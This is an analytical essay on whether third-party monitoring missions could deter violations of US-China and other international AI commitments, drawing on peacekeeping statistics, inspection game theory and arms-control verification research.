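# Can third-party monitoring missions deter violations of international AI agreements?

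## The agreements, the missions and the terms

A monitoring mission is a group of people or a set of instruments that an outside body sends to check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it and to report the findings. The United Nations has sent such missions to ceasefire lines since 1948, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does related work at nuclear plants. Governments have begun making promises to each other about artificial intelligence, but these are few, short and mostly vague. The United States and China have made the most prominent ones and have not arranged for anyone to check them.

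No outside body has monitored an AI agreement between rival states, so there is no direct evidence of whether monitoring would deter violations. The closest evidence comes from several decades of research on peacekeepers, observers and arms inspectors.

### Promises about AI between states

Most of the activity dates from the autumn of 2026. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments promised to hold another session in November, on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, which is not specific to AI, according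 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to adopt the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that Beijing respects the American wording, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), published by the news outlet 羊城派. The difference is harmless between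 diplomats, but it would matter more in an agreement if someone had to check compliance, because a "super intelligence incident" in the researchers' sense could exclude nearly every AI incident so far.

Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, gave a few more details in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation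 and competition* (2026). According to the account of the speech in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the channel is meant to let either country promptly warn the other of something serious.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification mechanism and would not restrain AI development in either country. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. That description seems right, because a government that never used the channel would break no law, and without a definition of an incident it would be hard to show that it had even broken a promise.

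It is unclear whether the November session took place. EconoTimes still listed it as due on 17 November. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but it does not mention a session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may treat the leaders' conversation as the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

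The public account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen comes from one side. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, quotes him giving two versions of the promise: that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version could cover a single drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large operation.

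In Xinhua's account of the same meeting, Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since short official summaries leave a lot out. A week later, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now, it is an understanding that one party has described in an interview, with no stated legal force and no one to check it.

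Xi and President Joe Biden made a clearer statement earlier, in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Lonergan quotes from the White House record of their meeting. The statement covers one decision about one class of weapon, so there is much less room to argue about what it means. But it appears in a meeting summary, not a treaty, and neither country gave the other a way to confirm it.

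The remaining commitment involves far more countries but has much less content. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 the member states told a group of experts to work out elements of an international instrument on these weapons without specifying what kind, so it need not be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures. Until there is a text, governments have promised only to negotiate, so a monitor would have nothing to check.

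### What a mission might have to check

These commitments, and the stricter ones people have proposed, differ greatly in what a monitor would need to see. In the table, "compute" means the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

| Commitment | Existing example | A violation | Where the evidence would be |
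|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying incidents | The US-China channel of September 2026 | A government learns of a serious incident and keeps quiet | Inside the company or ministry where it happened |
| Not using AI in a specified way | The Shenzhen understanding; the 2024 nuclear statement | A military lets software take a decision that it promised to leave to people | Command procedures and system logs, most of them secret |
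| Limiting training or compute | None between the United States and China | A developer trains a larger model, or uses more chips, than the agreement permits | Data centres, chip sales, electricity use |

A broken promise to notify is hard to detect, because a monitor would have to learn of the incident independently and then show that the government knew about it. The Soviet Union acknowledged the 1986 Chernobyl disaster only after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the fallout, and states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents later that year. Radiation crosses borders and anyone with a detector can measure it, but an AI system that escapes its operators' control on a company's internal network may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

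Restrictions on use pose a different difficulty, because the forbidden act and the permitted act can look identical from outside. A missile follows the same path whether an officer or software chose to launch it. Even from inside, "human involvement" can mean a commander who weighs the options for an hour or an operator who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds. To tell these cases apart, a monitor would need access to the records, and perhaps the exercises, of a nuclear-armed military, and militaries guard such access closely.

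Limits on training or compute at least give technical monitors something to measure, because large numbers of chips need buildings, power and cooling. The United States restricts the chips that China can buy, and in November 2026 it extended those rules to Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad, as AsiaOne reported. But these are unilateral export controls under which China has promised nothing, and American officials already enforce the rules without an outside mission.

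### Observers, peacekeepers and inspectors

An observer mission consists of unarmed people who can only watch, investigate and report, so they cannot stop an army that decides to advance. On an ordinary day, two military officers from different countries drive a marked vehicle along a set route, or sit in a post overlooking the ceasefire line, and write down what they see and hear. On many days they have little to record. On the Golan Heights, for instance, observers count the tanks and guns in zones where a 1974 agreement between Israel and Syria limits them. When one side complains of a violation, the observers go to the place, look at the damage, talk to both sides and file a report. Their headquarters then raises the matter with the liaison officers of the party at fault.

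An armed peacekeeping force does the same monitoring, but its troops can also put themselves between the parties. They run checkpoints, patrol buffer zones that neither army may enter, escort convoys, and stand guard near villages that expect an attack. UN troops have patrolled a buffer zone across Cyprus, about 180 kilometres long, since 1974. Peacekeepers usually carry light weapons and may fire in self-defence, and in many recent missions also to protect civilians. They are seldom strong enough to defeat either army, but an attacker has to go around or through them and face any political consequences.

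An inspectorate is a standing body that checks declared activities under a treaty, and the IAEA is the best known. A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. An inspector then visits the plant, compares the operator's records with the material there, counts and measures a sample of the items, checks that nobody has broken the agency's seals, and collects the recordings from its cameras. If the figures do not match, the inspector asks why, and there is often an ordinary explanation. If the state cannot or will not explain, the agency's governing board can report the state to the UN Security Council. Inspectors cannot punish anyone, and it is much harder for them to find an undeclared facility than a discrepancy at a declared one.

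A mission's mandate is the written authority that sets out its tasks, where it may go and whether it may use force. For UN missions this is normally a Security Council resolution, and for an inspectorate it is a treaty together with the agreements that each state signs under it. Mandates often result from hard bargaining, so the gaps in them tend to be deliberate. A mandate that let monitors visit only listed data centres would leave a government free to do as it liked in the others.

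Consent is a party's agreement to host a mission. A mission needs consent throughout its work, because a government that has second thoughts can delay visas, close roads, refuse particular nationalities or ask the mission to leave. A spoiler, an actor who gains from an agreement's failure, can therefore easily weaken a mission if they are in government. The United States and China each hold a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not impose a mission on either of them, and any monitoring of their AI promises would depend entirely on their consent.

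A third party is a state or organisation that is not bound by the commitment, or that acts independently of those who are. Governments can also detect violations with their own satellites and spies, and the United States and China have many of both. But a rival has reasons to exaggerate and to hide how it found out, and other countries know this. Countries can send a third party instead because more people may believe its report.

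### Usefulness and deterrence

Deterrence means keeping an actor from committing a violation by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A monitor might help by making discovery more likely, which raises the expected loss.

Monitoring can be useful without deterring anyone. An observer who establishes that an explosion was an accident may prevent a reprisal, and an AI monitor might do the same if it could show that a cyberattack came from a criminal group rather than a ministry. A mission can also reassure a government that its rival has been keeping its word all along. Lonergan recounts that Bessent presented the American proposal for an incident channel with a similar aim, to make the two leading AI powers less opaque to each other.

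Deterrence is a stricter test because it requires that a government would have violated the agreement if nobody had been watching, and that it held back because of the monitor. This is hard to observe. A border with observers may be quiet because of them, because both armies are exhausted, or because the UN sent the observers to a place where the fighting had already ended. A government may also respond to a monitor by moving the violation elsewhere, waiting until the mission leaves, or keeping the violation small enough to escape notice, and all of these can look like compliance in the mission's reports.

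Suppose a government under an AI agreement sees an advantage in hiding an incident, handing a launch decision to software or training a model beyond an agreed limit. Would it decide differently because an outside monitor was there? Answering that requires comparing its decision with a monitor to its decision without one, and only one of these can be observed.

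## How a monitor could deter a violation in theory

Unarmed observers can deter only governments that might either break a ceasefire or keep it, depending on what they expect to happen next. Observers cannot stop an army that has decided to attack, and an army with no wish to attack would hold back without them. The political scientist Fortna (2004) starts from this problem in *Interstate Peacekeeping*. She points out that most earlier writing on peacekeeping described what missions do without explaining why much stronger armies would behave differently because of them.

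### What a mission changes between two armies

No higher authority enforces a ceasefire between states. Each side holds its fire because the other does, and because it expects the other to hit back if it attacks. Fortna argues that this reciprocity works only under three conditions. Both sides must gain more from a lasting peace than from a quick attack. Each must believe that the other means to keep the ceasefire, or at least be confident of detecting an attack before its own army is overrun. And someone has to prevent or contain accidents, because a patrol that strays over the line can look like the start of an offensive.

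A war can resume because one government decides that attacking is worth it, because each government fears the other will strike first, or because a small incident sets off a round of retaliation. These causes often combine.

A mission can do a little to deter a deliberate attack. Observers along the line may notice troops massing, which reduces the attacker's element of surprise, and a buffer force physically blocks the way. In principle, a force could also act as a trip-wire that brings outside armies into the war, but Fortna notes that the UN has not usually answered ceasefire violations with force. Publicity is probably more important. When observers report that a government broke the ceasefire, it may face criticism in the Security Council and lose economic or military aid. Political scientists call the harm a government suffers when its violation becomes known "audience costs". These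 fall hardest on governments that depend on outside support, and Fortna claims only that they make an attack relatively less attractive, not that they outweigh its benefits.

The mission's contribution is less obvious when the problem is fear. A government knows without the UN's help when its soldiers are being shelled. But the aggressor will say that the other side fired first, so the victim's complaint is not credible by itself. Neutral observers can investigate and distinguish an unprovoked attack from a legitimate reply. Audience costs depend on this, because outsiders can punish the guilty party only if they know which one it is.

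Agreeing to host a mission also gives a rival evidence of a government's intentions. A government that is using a ceasefire to rearm has more to lose from intrusive observers than one that wants peace, so accepting them is some evidence that it wants peace, and a later demand that they leave is stronger evidence that it is rearming. Acceptance reveals much less if the mission may visit only a few agreed sites, because a government that plans to cheat risks little by hosting it.

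Fortna thinks peacekeepers' most important contribution may be how they handle accidents. After a shooting, they meet the local commanders and arrange for both sides to stop, which the commanders would find hard to do alone because neither wants to look weak. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ignoring an incursion invites another, and retaliating may restart the war. A formal complaint to the mission gives a leader a response between the two, and lets the quarrel continue as an argument about who did what.

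In Fortna's statistical test, peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present, but a mission could produce the same result by settling accidents and calming fears, without deterring violations.

### The simplest inspection game

Deterrence applies to a government that is deciding whether to deliberately violate an agreement. Game theorists have modelled this decision since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) presents the simplest model.

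Suppose a government gets 0 if it complies. If it violates and nobody finds out, it gains g. If the monitor catches it, it loses L, which includes sanctions, retaliation and embarrassment. With a detection probability of p, a violation is worth on average

(1 − p) × g − p × L

and this is negative, so that compliance pays, when

p > g / (g + L).

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so inspectors need to check a share of trips equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking one trip in twenty makes a calculating passenger indifferent between buying a ticket and riding without one. Rare inspections can deter violations if the penalty is large compared with the gain.

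Governments are usually in a worse position than the transport company because they cannot fine each other at will. Suppose a government would gain 10, in arbitrary units, from an undetected violation and lose 5 from a detected one. The chance of detection must then exceed 10/15, or 0.67, to deter it. If the rival's own satellites and spies would detect the violation half the time, violating is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the government does it.

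Suppose the government also faces an outside mission that would detect the violation 40% of the time by itself. If the mission and the satellites fail independently, the violation escapes both with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so they detect it with probability 0.7. Violating is now worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the government complies. Neither the mission nor the satellites would have deterred it alone. The table gives the same calculation for other gains and losses.

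| Gain (g) | Loss (L) | Detection needed | With intelligence alone (0.5) | With the mission as well (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | Violates | Complies |
| 10 | 15 | 0.40 | Complies | Complies |
| 20 | 15 | 0.57 | Violates | Complies |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.985 | Violates | Violates |

Raising the loss from 5 to 15 lowers the threshold to 0.4, which intelligence alone already exceeds. A mission may raise the loss through audience costs. Its public report may deter a violation even if the mission finds nothing that the rival's spies would have missed, because third countries are more likely to act on that report than on the rival's accusation.

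With a gain of 1,000, neither the mission nor the publicity matters much. To deter a violation, the detection rate would have to exceed 0.985, or the loss would have to exceed about 430 at a detection rate of 0.7. Critics of AI agreements have this case in mind when they argue that a state would defect because defecting could win the AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers compliance checks built into AI chips, answers that verification can make it harder for a defector to build a large lead. In the game, good monitoring can reduce g as well as raise p. If early discovery cut the gain from 1,000 to 20, the third row of the table would apply and the mission would change the state's decision. Whether early discovery can do that depends on how quickly a lead becomes decisive.

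The game also gives an answer to Fortna's puzzle. With a loss of 5, the mission changes the decision only if the prize is between 5 and about 11.7. Below that range intelligence already deters the violation, and above it the government cheats anyway. A well-run mission can therefore have no deterrent effect because the prize lies outside the range, and nobody can observe the size of the prize directly.

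The figure of 0.7 is also optimistic. The combined rate could reach 0.9 if the mission looks precisely where the satellites cannot see, but it stays at 0.5 if the mission finds only what the satellites would have found anyway, and a cheat will try to bring about the second case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a verification system detects a violation about as well as its weakest part does, because a rational cheat takes the route where discovery is least likely. If inspectors would detect an illegal training run 90% of the time at a declared data centre but only 20% of the time at a hidden one, the government should expect a 20% chance of detection.

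### Finding out in time

The simplest game counts the monitor as successful whenever it finds the violation, even years later, though a victim that learns of an attack after losing the war gains nothing from the discovery. The Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations judged an arms treaty by whether verification would allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating (O'Neill 1991, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*). Under this standard, small violations could go unnoticed, but the United States had to detect large ones while it could still respond.

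In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the same idea to a hypothetical agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. One country is six months behind the other. If it secretly continues development while the leader stays paused, it reaches the leader's frozen level after 12 months. The leader has to discover the violation within that window, and Gan assumes that it can then restart immediately. A monitor makes findings at random, at an average rate of m per month, so its chance of making at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

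Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Compared with keeping the agreement, a successful breakout gains 0.7 and a detected one loses 1.5. By the same formula as before, the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A monitor that takes 31 months on average to find a violation would meet this threshold.

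This threshold is surprisingly lax. Gan points out that a monitor that just meets it still misses 68% of breakouts. That doesn't matter if the government calculates correctly and has the payoffs Gan assumes, because it will never attempt one. A government that values a successful breakout more highly, or overestimates its ability to hide one, will try and will probably succeed. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for more than about 1.7 times as much, because beyond that the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

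The window also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries hold their AI systems at the same level. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, taking 8.6 months if it begins a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more. When the window falls below 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause, the required monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating, and the agreement can no longer hold voluntarily. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement hold for almost 32 months, while doubling it would make any agreement impossible from the start.

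Gan presents these dates as illustrations because nobody knows the payoffs. They also depend heavily on the assumption that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes that level, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first once it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little from a breakout and the dates would matter little. Gan's main result requires that a temporary lead be valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it against its rival immediately.

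Detection deters a violation only if the victim would respond. In Gan's model, the victim responds by restarting the race, which it prefers to waiting (a payoff of 1.0 against 0.6) even though racing is dangerous. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a two-country race at 40%. If that chance were above about 53% and the other numbers stayed the same, the victim would do better to stay paused while the other country cheated, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Agreements made because countries were terrified of racing could have this weakness. Research on AI verification has mostly focused on the chance of getting caught. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement for AI agreements, does not specify what response to detection would be needed to deter a violation.

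### Alarms that may be false

Monitors can also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that the other side is violating the agreement, and that the monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of the years with a violation and 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, it would raise 90 correct alarms in the 100 years with a violation and 45 false alarms in the 900 years without one. A government deciding whether to impose sanctions or restart an arms race would have to act on alarms that are wrong a third of the time.

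In response to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to give evidence that was as unambiguous as possible, O'Neill showed that this was the wrong thing to ask for. If a government improves its monitoring and its rival knows this, the rival is less likely to cheat, so an alarm becomes less believable. For example, suppose a better system detects 95% of violations, keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and reduces the yearly chance of a violation from 10% to 2%. Over 1,000 years it would raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so an alarm would be right only 28% of the time. The government would still be much safer, because there would be 20 violations instead of 100.

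He also objected to rating a system by its detection rate alone, because a monitor that accuses everyone all the time detects every violation. In 1979 the US Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale of this kind, on which a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence" and anything under 10% as "very low". A rating also has to include the rate of false alarms. A government that demands less evidence before making an accusation will usually detect more violations but also raise more false alarms.

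This gives an independent mission another use. In the example with a 10% chance of violation, an alarm from a second monitor, equally accurate and with errors unrelated to the first's, would raise the probability of a violation from 67% to 97%. Few governments would join sanctions based on a 67% probability. Unrelated errors are hard to ensure, however. A mission that only visits sites suggested by a rival's intelligence service, and interprets what it sees in light of that tip, may repeat the original mistake.

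False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because they punish honest governments. Avenhaus models this as a cost to the inspected state. If a false accusation costs 4 and happens a quarter of the time, honesty is worth −1 instead of 0. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, the detection threshold then rises from 0.67 to 0.73. The earlier combination of satellites and a mission, with a detection probability of 0.7, would no longer be enough.

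False alarms create a problem for the inspector too. If it expects everyone to comply, inspections bring only false alarms, so it would prefer to stop. Once it stops, states again have an incentive to violate. In Avenhaus's model, there is no stable outcome in which the state reliably complies unless the inspector can publicly commit in advance to inspecting and to a standard for raising an alarm. That seems a reasonable argument for a standing mission with a published mandate. A rival government that inspects at its own discretion and relaxes when relations improve cannot make that commitment as convincingly.

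### When the parties cannot enforce the deal themselves

The discussion so far has assumed that each side can retaliate. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, looked at what happens when a side cannot. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter argues that the enemies in civil wars were able to compromise, and often agreed on terms, but the agreements then collapsed.

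The difficulty is a credible commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot convincingly promise to do something that it will later have a reason not to do. States that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so if one cheats, the other is roughly where it was before. The parties to a civil war have to merge into one country, so at least one of them must eventually disarm, and it can then neither punish a violation nor survive one. Its opponent may promise to behave and mean it, but both know that the opponent will soon have an opportunity to win outright. Disarming gradually only postpones the danger. Walter suggests that even a plan that was 95% safe would often be unacceptable, because the remaining 5% is a risk of annihilation.

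Walter's solution is an outside guarantor that protects both sides through the transition. To be credible, the guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough military strength to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops stationed at strategic sites. She found that civil war talks always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. The comparison covers only 17 wars with serious negotiations, and it probably overstates what a guarantee can do because outside powers may have preferred to guarantee settlements that already looked promising.

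A mission that only watches and reports cannot meet Walter's conditions, but it may not need to meet them to deter violations. Information is most useful to a party that can act on it, as states that keep their armies can. Whether monitoring is enough therefore depends largely on whether an agreement leaves the parties able to resume what they gave up. Under a pause like Gan's, both countries keep their chips and researchers and can restart, so monitors could be enough. If an agreement required a country to destroy the means of restarting, its government might be unable to respond to a report of cheating. That government would want a guarantor, and no outside power is strong enough to coerce the United States or China.

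### Inspection that reveals too much

Monitoring may make agreements possible, but rivals seldom accept it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspection that shows whether a base contains banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

In one model of arms agreements, one state might secretly arm, and the other can respond with war or by arming itself. An agreement would save both states money, but it holds only if monitoring meets two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming unattractive. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the second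 sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, however much both sides would save.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible without the security problem, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open up until detection was good enough. Even if the state could arm fast and its rival could respond only slowly, the rival would be no worse off with perfect monitoring than with no agreement. So a prize of 1,000 in the table above does not rule out an agreement in principle. It pushes the required detection rate towards 1, and an agreement then depends on whether any government would tolerate the inspections needed to reach that rate.

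States have often resisted inspection even when they were not hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

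Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed its low stocks, which might have made France doubt British help against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards and so could be monitored without inspectors.

Well-designed technology can sometimes ease the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors checking for intermediate-range missiles be allowed to go almost anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. At one production site, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the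 factory was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, and the archives repeatedly show officials worrying about exposure. It is harder to tell when that worry was decisive. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the mid-1980s that their generals objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a reassessment of the risk, but it also suggests that officials can cite security to avoid embarrassment. In such cases, political pressure might make inspections possible where the model treats them as impossible.

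A third-party monitor could in principle remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. The inspected state would give the monitor full access, and the monitor would tell the other side only whether the state was complying. This is a stronger reason for using outsiders than neutrality alone, since a rival's own inspectors would learn the inspected state's secrets. But both sides have to trust the monitor. The other side may fear that a biased monitor will withhold evidence of cheating, while the inspected state may fear that its rival will plant spies in the mission, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

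### What the models leave out

Of the two main models of agreements, Gan's centers on the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes, while Coe and Vaynman's centers on the secrets and assumes that the financial cost is negligible. Monitoring that is affordable in Gan's model could reveal too much in Coe and Vaynman's, and narrower inspections that protect secrets might have to be more frequent, which would raise the cost. Neither model shows that rivals will reach an agreement that would benefit them both. Gan points out that even with adequate monitoring, a race remains a possible equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to advance, its best reply is to advance too.

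All the models treat a state as a single decision-maker that knows the odds of getting caught. In practice, a ministry might break an agreement without telling the head of government, and whoever decides will have to guess the detection rate. That uncertainty could deter a cautious leader more than the true odds would, or encourage one who is overconfident about secrecy. O'Neill's model also lets a state choose only between violating and complying, whereas a government can test a monitor with a small violation, see whether anyone complains, and then try a larger one.

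Finally, the models assume that detection leads to punishment, but a government that discovers cheating may keep quiet. Publishing the evidence can reveal how the government obtained it, which makes the next violation harder to find. It can also persuade other parties that cheating is common and that they would be foolish to comply. Coe and Vaynman cite research on nuclear intelligence by Carnegie and Carson that describes this dilemma. A government that expects its rival to stay silent for such reasons will treat L as close to zero, even if it is sure that the rival will find out.

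## Statistical studies of whether peace lasts longer with peacekeepers

Fortna found that, among ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997, war resumed more often after those with peacekeepers than after those without. Hers is the most relevant of the statistical studies because AI agreements are also between governments.

She counts each pair of states separately, so Israel's July 1948 ceasefire with five Arab states makes up five of her 48 ceasefires. International personnel went to 34 of the 48. War broke out again in 18 of those 34 cases, but in only 3 of the 14 that had no mission. Her appendix names the mission in each case, so the figures can also be split by type of mission.

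| Mission | Ceasefires | War resumed before 1998 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Unarmed monitors | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| Armed force | 8 | 3 | 38% |

### Why the raw figures mislead

Nobody sends peacekeeping missions at random, so comparing ceasefires with and without them can mislead. Missions that help can look harmful if they go to ceasefires that were already more likely to fail, and missions that do nothing can look helpful if they go to ones that were already less likely to fail. Statisticians call this selection bias.

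Even if missions make ceasefires less likely to fail, ceasefires with missions can fail more often than those without, because missions may go mostly to ceasefires that are hard to keep. In an invented set of 80 ceasefires, half are hard to keep and half are easy. A hard one fails 80% of the time without a mission and 60% with one, while an easy one fails 20% of the time without a mission and 10% with one. If 30 of the 40 missions go to hard ceasefires, 19 of the 40 ceasefires with missions fail (48%), compared with 14 of the 40 without (35%).

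Peacekeepers seem to have gone more often where war was already more likely to resume. Fortna first tested which ceasefires attract peacekeepers. The clearest result was that peacekeepers were much more likely to go where the fighting had ended in a draw, the outcome most likely to lead to another war. No mission went to the three pairs of states in which one side had conquered the other or replaced its government, and peace there was very stable. New missions were also more likely after wars with many participants and after wars between evenly matched states.

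On balance, peacekeepers went to the harder cases, despite a few patterns in the opposite direction. For example, new missions were less likely after wars that had threatened a state's existence.

### What Fortna found after adjusting for difficulty

A simple count of failures also ignores how long each ceasefire lasted before it failed. Israel and Iraq kept their second ceasefire for almost 25 years, from 1948 to 1973, with UN observers in the region. It counts the same as the first ceasefire between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which lasted three weeks in 1992 with no mission.

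Duration analysis uses the length of each peace instead. It estimates the hazard, the risk that war breaks out in a given period if peace has lasted until then. A ceasefire that still held when the data ended counts as having lasted at least that long, so the researcher does not have to assume it will last forever. Each factor in the model multiplies the hazard by a number called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the risk of war, and a ratio of 0.75 cuts it by a quarter.

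The ratio for peacekeepers in Fortna's model describes their effect with other factors held constant, including how the war ended, the death toll, the balance of power and later shifts in it, and earlier disputes between the two states.

With these adjustments, the result reversed. The risk of another war was more than 85% lower when peacekeepers of any kind were present than when there was no mission. Unarmed monitors reduced the risk by 85% and armed forces by 90%. If a ceasefire had a 10% risk of collapse each year, an 85% reduction would lower that to 1.5% and raise the chance of ten years of peace from 35% to 86%.

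The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. Fortna reports that the effects of the two mission types are jointly significant, so the pattern would be unlikely to occur by chance if neither type made a difference. This does not show that armed forces do better than monitors, and with only eight armed cases, the gap between 85% and 90% is no evidence that they do. When she also adjusted for demilitarised zones and arms control measures, the estimates stayed the same but became less precise, and some were no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

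Several of her choices make the estimates cautious. She counts a pair as monitored even if the observers were left over from an earlier war and no longer did much, as in the Middle East after 1967. When a mission leaves and the peace continues, she doesn't credit the mission with the later years. Historians are also more likely to have recorded a ceasefire that collapsed within days if observers saw it, which would make missions look less effective.

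A bigger concern is that the data contain few separate conflicts. All 15 failures under unarmed monitors came from two rivalries, Israel with its Arab opponents and India with Pakistan. The 11 monitored ceasefires that held are not much more varied. Four are between pairs of countries in the Korean War, including the only ceasefire between the United States and China, and Fortna thinks nuclear deterrence alone could explain that peace. Three come from the 1991 Gulf War. In Vietnam in 1973, events quickly made the monitors irrelevant, and the observers between India and Pakistan after 1971 were inactive.

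That leaves El Salvador and Honduras after 1969, and Iran and Iraq after 1988, as the clearest cases of active monitors and a peace that held. Monitors also get credit for the years before a ceasefire failed, such as the nearly 17 years of peace between India and Pakistan that ended in 1965. Fortna adjusts her margins of error for the links between cases, but this does not add independent conflicts to the data. The 85% estimate is best read as evidence that monitored ceasefires lasted longer than their difficulty would suggest, not as a forecast for future ones.

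### The studies that found no benefit

Fortna reviews earlier research on the UN and conflicts between states, which reached contradictory conclusions. Ernst Haas judged UN military operations moderately or greatly successful in almost every case, but he graded only disputes that governments had referred to an international organisation, so he had nothing to compare them with.

Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Michael Brecher compared crises from 1945 to 1975 with and without UN involvement. UN involvement made an agreement more likely but no difference to whether the same states had another crisis within five years. They had also shown that the UN tends to get involved in the most serious crises, but they did not adjust for this in the comparison.

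In 1996, Paul Diehl, Jennifer Reifschneider and Paul Hensel adjusted for the level of violence, the history of the conflict, relative power and the outcome of the crisis, and still found no significant effect on whether conflict recurred. They tracked recurrence for ten years, according to Di Salvatore and Ruggeri's *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations* (2017).

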